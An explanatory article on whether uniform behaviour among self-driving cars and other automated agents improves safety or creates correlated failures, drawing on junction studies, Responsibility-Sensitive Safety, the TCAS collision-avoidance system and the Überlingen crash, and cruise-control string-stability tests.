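# Whether Uniform Behaviour Among Self-Driving Cars and Other AI Agents Makes Systems Safer or More Fragile

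## What does it mean for machines to act alike?

Many autonomous systems, from driverless taxis to trading programs, run on thousands of copies of the same software. These copies tend to respond to a given situation far more uniformly than people would. Some engineers and safety advocates expect this uniformity to make the machines easier to predict and better at keeping out of each other's way, while others expect it to make them fail at the same moment and for the same reason.

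Suppose roadworks have covered the lane markings at a junction and a temporary stop sign faces the wrong way. Of a thousand human drivers who pass through in a day, some will stop, some will creep forward, some will copy the car in front, and a few will make mistakes of different kinds. A thousand driverless cars on the same software release will nearly all get through if the software can handle the misplaced sign, and nearly all make the same mistake for the same reason if it can't. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had cars in 15 US cities that kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle".

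### Terms

An agent is a machine, such as a self-driving car, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule or trained model π that maps an observation o to an action a, written a = π(o). Some policies include randomness and instead return a probability for each possible action. Two cars with the same policy can still act differently because they observe different things. For example, one may stand two metres further back, with a van blocking one of its cameras.

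Uniformity is the degree to which different agents do the same thing in the same situation. One simple measure is the probability that two randomly chosen agents would take the same action in a given situation. Suppose that at an unusual junction 50% of human drivers stop, 30% creep forward and 20% copy the car in front (invented figures). Two random drivers then match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If two cars have the same non-random policy and exactly the same view, the probability is 1. It should be somewhat lower in real fleets because positions, sensors and software versions differ between cars.

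In a monoculture, most agents or decision-makers in a domain rely on the same or very similar systems. The word comes from farming, where it means a single crop. Monoculture differs from uniformity, which is about what agents do, and either can occur without the other. Cars from two companies with separately written software all stop at a red light, which is uniform behaviour without a monoculture. Whether there is a monoculture also depends on the domain. A city with a single robotaxi operator has a monoculture among its robotaxis even if people drive most of the cars on its streets.

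Correlated failures tend to occur together because agents share a cause, such as a software fault or a lost connection. If one car misreads a stop sign, every other car on the same software release is much more likely to misread it too, so the chance that two such cars both fail is higher than the product of their separate chances. Flat tyres, by contrast, are almost independent from one car to the next.

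### What the machines share

"The same system" can mean at least four things: the same traffic rules and standards, the same software or trained model, the same training data, or the same infrastructure (cloud services, maps and remote staff). Cars can share one of these and differ in the rest.

Machines act alike in the most limited sense when they only share rules. Around 2018, according to Digital Trends' *Can't we all just drive along?*, two start-ups, nuTonomy and Voyage, each published a framework for how a self-driving car should behave at a four-way stop or near a reversing car, and hoped other developers would build on it. Such a rule settles who goes first at a junction, but each company still works out how its cars recognise the junction, so a flaw in one company's vision software doesn't spread to the others.

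Vehicles of different brands and types can share driving software. The Chinese company Pony AI developed its current robotaxis with BAIC, GAC and Toyota, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It says the abilities it trains into its "AI driver" carry over from taxis to trucks. WeRide, a Chinese rival, reports in a similar filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), more than 100,000 deliveries of its driving system for ordinary passenger cars, across several models. Vehicles that look unrelated may therefore share a driving fault.

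Training data are harder to see from outside. Digital Trends describes a proposal for companies to pool their records of rare events, such as debris on the road or a car that swerves without warning. Each company would then replay the events in a simulator to test its own system, so the companies' software would stay separate but their data would overlap. This should help every participant with the events in the pool, but not with events missing from it, and models that learn from the same records may share the gaps in those records.

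Infrastructure outside the car includes remote assistance, in which human staff answer a driverless car's questions or guide it from a distance. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving technology and the remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and run the rest of the operation, so fleets with different owners depend on one support service. Rivals that wrote their software separately can also rely on the same outside service. Uber's app dispatches Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), and WeRide takes bookings through Uber too. In an Uber outage, both companies would presumably lose passengers, but their cars would drive as usual. The loss of a mobile network or of remote staff is more serious, and whole robotaxi fleets have already come to a halt at once.

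### How large the fleets are

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, so these figures come from the press. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates for single cities: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The thousand cars at the odd junction are slightly fewer than the estimated San Francisco fleet.

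Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Dividing the daily figure by press estimates of the number of Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles gives at most about 24 rides per car per day. WeRide reports 21 a day for its cars in China, so the press estimates look about right.

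The Chinese operators give more exact numbers. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 2,300 on October 31, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Its whole driverless fleet, which also includes buses and street sweepers, was roughly 4,100 vehicles. Baidu reports the reach and distance of its service, Apollo Go, which was present in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together had around 9,000 robotaxis in the autumn of 2026, running driving software from only three companies.

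### The case for one system and the case for several

The first argument for uniformity is that it makes cars easier to predict. A car that runs the same policy as the car opposite can, in principle, predict it perfectly by working out what it would do in the other car's position. Two such cars can settle who goes first without signalling. Engineers also have only one set of faults to find, and they can apply each repair to every car.

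Deborah Hersman, then head of the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, argued to Digital Trends around 2018 that a single system with "clear failure modes" would be easier to understand and would end the race to be first on the market. This is mainly an argument about oversight, and it would hold even if the cars never encountered one another on the road.

Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, the company Ford had hired to build its self-driving system, argued against a single system. Salesky warned that it would lock everyone in and might shut out later improvements. Salesky also appealed to "design diversity", an old principle of fault-tolerant engineering: if separate teams build separate systems, a fault in one is less likely to be present in the others. This argument depends on how independently the systems fail, which needs to be measured.

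In 2007 Salesky helped build the winning car in the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars that the US defence research agency DARPA held on a closed course. Cars from competing teams interacted there without trouble, and Salesky later reported no bad interactions between Argo's cars and those of other companies in the Bay Area or Pittsburgh. If this holds generally, cars do not need common software to interact safely, and common traffic rules may be enough. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a competitor in the industry and from a time when the cars were few and mostly test vehicles.

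Hersman and Salesky were partly talking about different layers. Hersman wanted one driving system. Salesky objected to that, but the cars in the Urban Challenge all had to obey the same rules of the road. The two disagree about how predictable common rules alone can make cars, and how much protection separate software adds.

### Cars at junctions without signals

Both sides assume that automated cars behave more alike than people do. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology tested this using two public collections of recordings from real streets. Waymo's holds about 570 hours of driving from six US cities. The other holds more than 1,000 hours from Palo Alto, California, where the ride-hailing company Lyft ran 20 automated cars. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) posted a first version of the article under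 the same title, and the Waymo release dates from April 2024, so the results describe earlier cars than those on the road in late 2026.

The researchers looked for junctions with a stop sign on every approach. No driver has built-in priority there, so the order of passing depends on how the drivers behave. They picked out pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or merged. They counted a pair as a conflict if the second vehicle reached the meeting point less than ten seconds after the first had left it, and at least one of them had changed speed by more than 3 metres per second. They found 1,185 crossing and 1,424 merging conflicts. In 473 of these conflicts, an automated car went second, after a human driver.

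The researchers measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the meeting point and the second vehicle arriving there. They also calculated required braking, the hardest deceleration the second vehicle would have needed to stop short of the meeting point. At speed v and distance d this is v²/2d, and they took the highest value during the approach. For example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second, 20 metres from the point, would need to decelerate at 0.625 metres per second squared. The researchers also recorded the second vehicle's speed at the meeting point and its acceleration from a standstill.

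The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of each measure for the second vehicle when a human drove the first. In each cell, the human figure comes first and the automated one second. A lower number means more similar behaviour.

| Spread among second vehicles | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required braking (m/s²) | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
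| Acceleration from standstill (m/s²) | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| Time gap (s) | 1.52 / 1.74 | 1.88 / 1.69 | 2.18 / 1.30 | 2.38 / 1.68 |
| Speed at meeting point (m/s) | 1.36 / 1.37 | 2.16 / 2.23 | 1.59 / 1.52 | 1.65 / 0.99 |

Required braking varied about half as much among automated cars as among people, and acceleration varied less still in most cases, which fits the common assumption that machines act alike. But the speed of Waymo's cars varied as much as that of human drivers, and their time gaps were only slightly more regular than people's in merges and less regular in crossings. Lyft's cars were more uniform than Waymo's and also more cautious, leaving an average gap of 7.4 seconds in crossings, compared with 5.3 for Waymo's cars and between 4 and 5 for people.

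These numbers are uncertain, partly because only 48 of the merges had a Waymo car in second place. The ten-second limit may also make Lyft's cars look more regular than they were. Their average gap was above seven seconds, so some of their longest waits probably went uncounted. More fundamentally, every conflict was a different situation, and uniformity means acting alike in the same situation. A single policy that adjusts closely to traffic will produce widely varying speeds across a thousand junctions, so Waymo's cars could show a human-like spread even if every one of them would have done the same thing in the same place. Replaying one junction to many copies of the software would measure uniformity directly.

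The study also suggests that a fleet can behave very regularly and still puzzle the people around it. When human drivers went second, their required braking averaged 0.69 to 0.89 metres per second squared behind an automated car, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 behind another human. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that people could not tell whether the automated car was yielding or going, and so slowed down late. They had no crash data to check whether this leads to collisions. People also seemed to push ahead of Lyft's cars more often than Waymo's, probably because Lyft's drove so cautiously.

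Drivers who meet several makes of automated car that behave differently may misjudge what any of them will do. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that standardising some behaviour across manufacturers could make roads safer, at least while people and automated cars share them. They leave open which behaviour should be the standard, since the most cautious cars in their data were also the ones that people took advantage of.

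## How do shared rules help machines avoid collisions?

A driver who goes through a green light at 50 km/h trusts the cross traffic to stop at the red. Without that trust, everyone would have to slow down at every junction. The strongest argument for uniformity among machines is that a shared rule could justify the same trust in all their movements. If all agents follow a known rule, each needs to prepare only for what that rule permits. With a well-chosen rule, engineers may be able to prove that no two agents will collide. Researchers have worked out such a rule for cars in detail, and airliners have used one since 1990.

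### A safe gap between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought nobody could establish safety by counting test miles. They put the risk of a fatal accident for human drivers at about one in a million per hour, and assumed the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show this with test drives at 30 miles per hour, a company would have to cover about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about the driving rules doesn't require that much driving.

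RSS quantifies the legal "duty of care", the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The simplest case is one car behind another on a single-lane road. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap d is

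d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, and a the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car promises to brake at b or harder, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

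Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, it covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 40.4 metres. The "two-second rule" for human drivers, which Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* compares with the formula, gives 40 metres at this speed. If both cars are known to brake at 8 m/s², the gap drops to about 12.8 metres.

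| Rear car brakes at least at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most at (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 17.8 |
| 4 | no limit | 65.4 |

Most of the 40.4 metres comes from the mismatch between the two cars' brakes. If both cars brake at the same rate b, their braking distances nearly cancel and the formula reduces to 10.25 + 20.5/b, so two cars with weak brakes need only slightly more room than two with strong ones. Most of the remaining gap is the distance the rear car covers before it reacts.

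The drop from 40.4 to 12.8 metres comes entirely from the rear car's brakes, which its makers can test whatever is in front of it. Uniformity helps with the front car's brakes, which the rear car can't test, because two cars of the same model should have the same braking limit. Behind an unfamiliar car that might brake at 10 m/s², the rear car would have to leave 17.8 metres instead of 12.8. A fleet could also adopt a rule never to brake harder than 4 m/s², which would allow a gap of 15.4 metres even if the rear car had weak brakes, but a car should brake harder than that when a child runs into the road.

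Machines can also keep shorter gaps because they react faster than people. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, put human reaction times at about 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, two cars that both brake at 8 m/s² need 40.3 metres between them. Much of the space that machines save therefore comes from reacting quickly, and they would save it even if they all behaved differently.

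A short gap is safe only if the figures used to calculate it are right. Suppose the rear car leaves 12.8 metres because it is programmed with a braking rate of 8 m/s², but on worn tyres it manages only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the front car about two seconds after the front car starts to brake, at a closing speed of about 11 metres per second (39 km/h). Every car programmed with the same wrong figure would leave the same short gap.

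### Why no collision occurs if every car complies

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and it requires the rear car to make a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not move off.

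The proof that the rear car never hits the front car goes by induction, with each step returning to a safe situation:

1. When the rear car first sets off, the gap is safe, because the rule forbids it to set off otherwise.
2. The cars can't touch unless the gap first becomes smaller than d, so no collision happens while the gap is safe.
3. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car starts its proper response. The formula for d leaves just enough room for it to stop, even if the front car brakes at its limit.
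4. The response ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at a standstill, where it waits until the gap is safe. The argument then starts again from step 2.

Step 3 depends on finding the moment when the cars are closest. The proof in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, shows that this is either at the start or when the rear car comes to a halt, so checking those two moments is enough. The formal verification in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows that from any starting gap shorter than d, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a collision. To shorten the gap and keep the guarantee, engineers therefore have to change one of the assumptions, because cleverer driving alone isn't enough.

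On a single-lane road, the front car only has to avoid reversing and avoid braking harder than B, which its brakes and tyres ensure if B is high enough. A self-driving car can therefore safely follow a human driver who doesn't know about RSS. With several lanes, cars can also move sideways into each other, and then both have duties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if all cars comply at all times. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise lists constraints that all the vehicles involved must meet for the proof to hold.

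The rule also has to work when a car has many neighbours. Under RSS, a car works out separately the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration, then obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out how easily a slightly different rule would fail. If the rule also told a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car caught between that one and a braking car in front would have to speed up and slow down at once, and could still crash even if every car obeyed the rule.

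### When people don't follow the rule and sensors are wrong

The most obvious objection is that people share the road and do not drive by RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it drive into it. In mixed traffic, RSS therefore has a more limited goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. For example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

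Engineers can also protect a car against unpredictable drivers by choosing cautious values in the formula, but this requires longer gaps between cars. If the rear car allows for unlimited braking by the car ahead, it has to treat that car as already stationary, which gives the 65.4 metres in the last row of the table. Traffic could not flow normally with gaps that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver, human or machine, may expect of the others.

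Cao and colleagues tested the RSS distance among drivers who ignore it. They simulated a car on a three-lane highway 15,000 times, for up to 30 seconds each. The other drivers were deliberately aggressive and aimed to follow only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the car in front. A safeguard made the simulated car brake hard whenever the gap was smaller than the RSS distance. The car still had 61 collisions in about 7,200 kilometres, because cars in the next lane could cut in and then brake hard. They estimate that this corresponds to about 8 collisions per million kilometres in ordinary traffic.

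The safeguard used only RSS's following distance and could only brake, so the test left out the rules on sideways movement and evasion. Under the full rules, a driver who cuts in too closely would also be at fault. Still, the result suggests that compliant neighbours provide a good part of the protection. The RSS safeguard also braked hard often, 666 times in all. A safeguard that Cao and colleagues had trained to judge when braking was necessary braked hard 420 times and had slightly fewer collisions, 54. They partly blame the long gaps that RSS requires, which differ from normal driving. Drivers may also be tempted to move into a long gap, much as they pushed ahead of Lyft's cautious cars at junctions.

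The proof assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, so it doesn't cover sensor errors. Suppose both cars brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is 18. The front car will stop 4.75 metres short of the predicted point, so the rear car needs a gap of about 17.6 metres but has left only 12.8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object. This makes errors rarer if the two systems fail independently, which the RSS proof can't establish.

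### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

In RSS, cars avoid each other without exchanging any messages. Airliners coordinate by radio, using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. The version on large airliners, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the system in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II*. Above 20,000 feet, an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS II goes roughly like this:

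1. TCAS on each aircraft sends radio queries to nearby transponders, devices that reply automatically with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It uses the replies to track how far away each aircraft is, in what direction and at what height.
2. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left until they are closest. Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
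3. With about 48 seconds left, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft. With about 35 seconds left, TCAS prepares an instruction if the two would also pass too close in height.
4. It projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
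5. It sends its choice to the other aircraft in the form of a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, it limits the other TCAS to descending. A TCAS that has already received such a message normally takes the opposite direction.
6. Occasionally both aircraft detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher address, a number that identifies it, then reverses its choice.

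The tie-break in the last step is needed partly because the aircraft are so alike. Two copies of the same logic in mirror-image positions will tend to reach the same answer, which is also why identical cars can deadlock at a junction. The aircraft's address numbers differ regardless of the encounter, so they can be used to break the tie.

TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. FAA safety studies estimated that it would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. Aircraft without TCAS also benefit if they have a transponder that reports their altitude, because TCAS on the other aircraft can still direct its pilots out of the way.

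### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS II equipment. According to the timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

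The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instruction. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb, but the crew continued to descend, and the controller repeated the order to descend. TCAS then instructed the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

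Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines, and the controller was working alone at two screens. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, the controller was dealing with another aircraft and did not take in the message. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, also notes that the late order for the Tupolev to descend would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The crash happened because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

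Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's orders as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. DHL's training used FAA guidance that clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller had priority. The BFU found that the rules from international bodies, national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer were partly contradictory.

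A near miss in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions. A Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend, despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. The crews saw each other in time, but the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended a worldwide rule that TCAS instructions take priority over controllers', and audits to check whether all users respond in the same way.

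This is strong evidence for a uniform rule. The two aircraft had compatible systems that coordinated a safe solution, but the pilots did not respond uniformly. Self-driving cars have no pilot to overrule the software, but they can still receive conflicting instructions, such as when a police officer waves a car through a junction where its programming requires it to give way. Unless every car resolves that conflict in the same way, one may go when another predicts that it will wait.

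### Booking a path through a junction

A single authority at each junction would avoid such conflicts. In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed replacing traffic lights with a reservation system for self-driving cars. An approaching car would send its expected arrival time, speed and route to a computer at the junction. The computer would divide the junction into small squares and simulate the car's path across them. If every square was free when the car would cross it, the computer would grant the reservation. Otherwise the car would have to slow down and send another request. No car could enter without a reservation.

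In Dresner and Stone's simulations, cars from different directions crossed through gaps in each other's traffic with much less delay than at traffic lights. But every car needs a radio and must arrive at its booked time, and the scheme fails if even one human driver arrives without a booking. They later added traffic lights back in for human drivers, but this lost much of the time saved when many of the cars had human drivers. Researchers have since developed versions for mixed traffic, but the idea seems to have stayed mostly in simulation and small trials. Robotaxis in 2026 still use the same lights and stop signs as everyone else.

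### Common rules with different software

Machines can follow the same rule without running the same program. RSS specifies the gap a car must keep and how it must respond when the gap is too small, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that it leaves the implementation to engineers. Two companies could write their software separately, which would keep one company's programming errors out of the other's cars, and each could still rely on the other's cars to follow the rule. To this extent, Hersman's wish for predictable behaviour and Salesky's wish for separately designed systems are compatible.

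Aviation already uses shared rules to avoid collisions. Bendix-King and Honeywell each built equipment for TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, to the same performance standard. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, describes the newer ACAS X family of systems as an alternative to TCAS II that is fully interoperable with it. An aircraft can therefore switch to ACAS X without waiting for the rest of the world's fleet to do so.

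However, separate software does not protect against a mistake in the rule itself. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, discuss a safety vulnerability in TCAS II, the worldwide standard. According to the FAA booklet, version 7.0 could fail to reverse its instructions when it should if two aircraft were close in height and both descending, with one pilot obeying TCAS and the other not. The fault was in the standard logic, so buying from a different manufacturer would not have avoided it. The corrected standard, version 7.1, came out in June 2008, almost six years after Überlingen, and the FAA expected aircraft to start using it only in 2010 or 2011.

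Version 7.1 also changed a spoken instruction. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite and flew closer to the other aircraft. Because the standard set the wording, this flaw too had reached many cockpits at once. The new wording is "level off, level off".

Standards bodies have begun to take up RSS for cars. A 2019 Chinese industry standard uses it to define the minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response. Mobileye also lists IEEE 2846, an engineering standard on the safety of automated driving decisions, as related work. Such a standard would let competing companies keep their own software, but they would still depend on one another's figures for braking and response time. If a figure were too optimistic for wet roads, every company's cars would leave too short a gap.

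## Do identical cars drive more smoothly in a line than mixed ones?

A safe following distance stops a car from hitting the one in front, but it doesn't guarantee smooth traffic. If the first car in a line slows a little, the second may slow slightly more and the third more again, until cars further back stop for no visible reason. Making the cars identical doesn't necessarily prevent this, because they all react in the same way, and if that reaction is a poor one, every car in the line repeats it.

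### Cruise control with and without radio

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) manages a car's speed while a person steers. The driver chooses a top speed and a following gap. The car holds the chosen speed on a clear road and slows to keep the gap when its radar detects a slower car ahead. Most systems define the gap as a time, so the distance grows with speed. A gap of 1.2 seconds is 24 metres at 20 metres per second and 36 metres at 30. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), reports that the first passenger cars with ACC went on sale in Japan in 1995 and that most models now offer it.

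With ACC, a car can react only once the car in front has measurably changed its speed or distance. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) shortens this delay by also letting cars exchange data by radio, such as their speed and the acceleration they are about to apply. A following car can then start to brake at almost the same moment as the car in front. In a 2010 test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, the radio link allowed a time gap of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary ACC. Engineers call a line of cars coordinated by radio a platoon.

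### How a small slowdown grows

A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Each car responds to the speed changes of the car ahead, so the effects multiply. If every car in a line of identical cars makes the disturbance 1.1 times as large, it reaches about 2.6 times its original size after ten cars (1.1¹⁰) and about 6.7 times after twenty. A car that halves the disturbance offsets about seven of these cars, because 1.1⁷ is roughly 2.

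The table shows what happens to a slowdown of 5 km/h by the end of a line of twenty following cars.

| Cars in the line | Overall factor | Slowdown at the end (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that amplify by 1.1 | 6.7 | 34 |
| 19 that amplify by 1.1, 1 that halves | 3.1 | 15 |
| 17 that amplify by 1.1, 3 that halve | 0.63 | 3 |
| 20 that reduce by 5% | 0.36 | 2 |

The best and worst results in the table both come from lines of twenty identical cars. Uniformity makes a line smoother only if the cars' shared controller (the software that sets their acceleration) damps disturbances. If it amplifies them, a few cars with a different controller can make the rest drive more smoothly.

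A simple model of cruise control shows where the amplification comes from. In this model, a car aims for a speed equal to its gap s divided by a time gap T, and corrects its speed v with the acceleration (s/T − v)/τ. The relaxation time τ measures how slowly it corrects. The car always settles down eventually behind a car moving at constant speed. But Korbmacher and colleagues show that a line of such cars is string stable only if T is at least 2τ, so a car with a relaxation time of one second needs a time gap of at least two seconds. With a shorter time gap, the car lets the distance shrink too far before it brakes, and then has to go slower than the car in front to widen it again.

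If the relaxation time is one second and the time gap is 1.17 seconds, these equations give an amplification of up to 1.1 per car, as in the example. The amplification is strongest when the car in front slows down and speeds up about once every ten seconds. Identical cars are all most sensitive to the same rhythm, so at that rhythm every car amplifies the disturbance by the full 1.1. Different models that each amplify by up to 1.1, but at different rhythms, will produce slightly less total amplification. This small advantage doesn't make mixed lines stable.

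### Road tests of commercial cruise control

For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In each test, a lead car drove a set pattern of speeds and the test car followed with its adaptive cruise control on. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving, fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and checked whether a line of such cars would be string stable. None of the seven cars was string stable at either the shortest or the longest gap setting.

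The next test put one of the models in an actual line. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph, with ACC on its shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and each car behind it braked harder than the one before. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, so the system handed control back to the driver. An increase from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars means that each car multiplied the slowdown by about 1.23 on average.

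The fitted model underestimated the problem, predicting a slowdown of only 21 mph. Gunter and colleagues also simulated uniform lines of the other car models. One failed in lines of more than four cars at its shortest gap setting, while another coped with lines of up to 15. The risk from a uniform line depends heavily on which car model it contains.

These tests did not compare identical cars with a mixture. Korbmacher and colleagues describe Swedish tests, published in 2020, in which five cars from four manufacturers also showed clear signs of string instability. The ACC took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react, and mixing makes doesn't solve the problem if all the cars react slowly. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that the ACC in commercial cars is still not string stable, because manufacturers put comfort and a smooth ride for the individual driver first. They add that it often keeps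 traffic less stable than human drivers do.

A 2014 experiment, also in their review, gives better evidence that the controller is important. Its four cars could use either ACC or CACC. The line was unstable with ACC, and switching to CACC was enough to make it stable. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports string stability for a four-vehicle platoon in which each vehicle uses data from the two ahead of it.

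Work published in 2026 is still largely about better controllers. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) proposes one that needs no radio link, and *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) deals with adding cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) to older cars. Korbmacher and colleagues are unsure whether CACC will become widespread soon.

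### One different car on a ring road

In 2008 Japanese researchers showed that a jam can form without any obstacle. They had 22 people drive evenly spaced cars round a circular track, and small variations in their driving soon grew into a stop-and-go wave. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with one car that could control its own speed (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017).

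The researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a track 260 metres around and told the drivers to follow the car ahead without falling behind, and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every run. After at least 45 seconds of unsteady traffic, the researchers switched the special car to a different way of driving, while the other drivers carried on as before.

The main controller kept the car at a set speed close to the traffic's average unless the gap in front grew short. In that case the controller slowed the car towards the speed of the one ahead, and stopped it if the gap became very short. The car therefore let a gap open when the traffic ahead sped up and used that space when the traffic slowed, so the cars behind had less reason to brake.

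In a second run, a trained human driver did the same thing without automation. In a third, a controller calculated the target speed from the car's own recent speeds. The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control.

| Measure | Automated, set speed | Trained human driver | Automated, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
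| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
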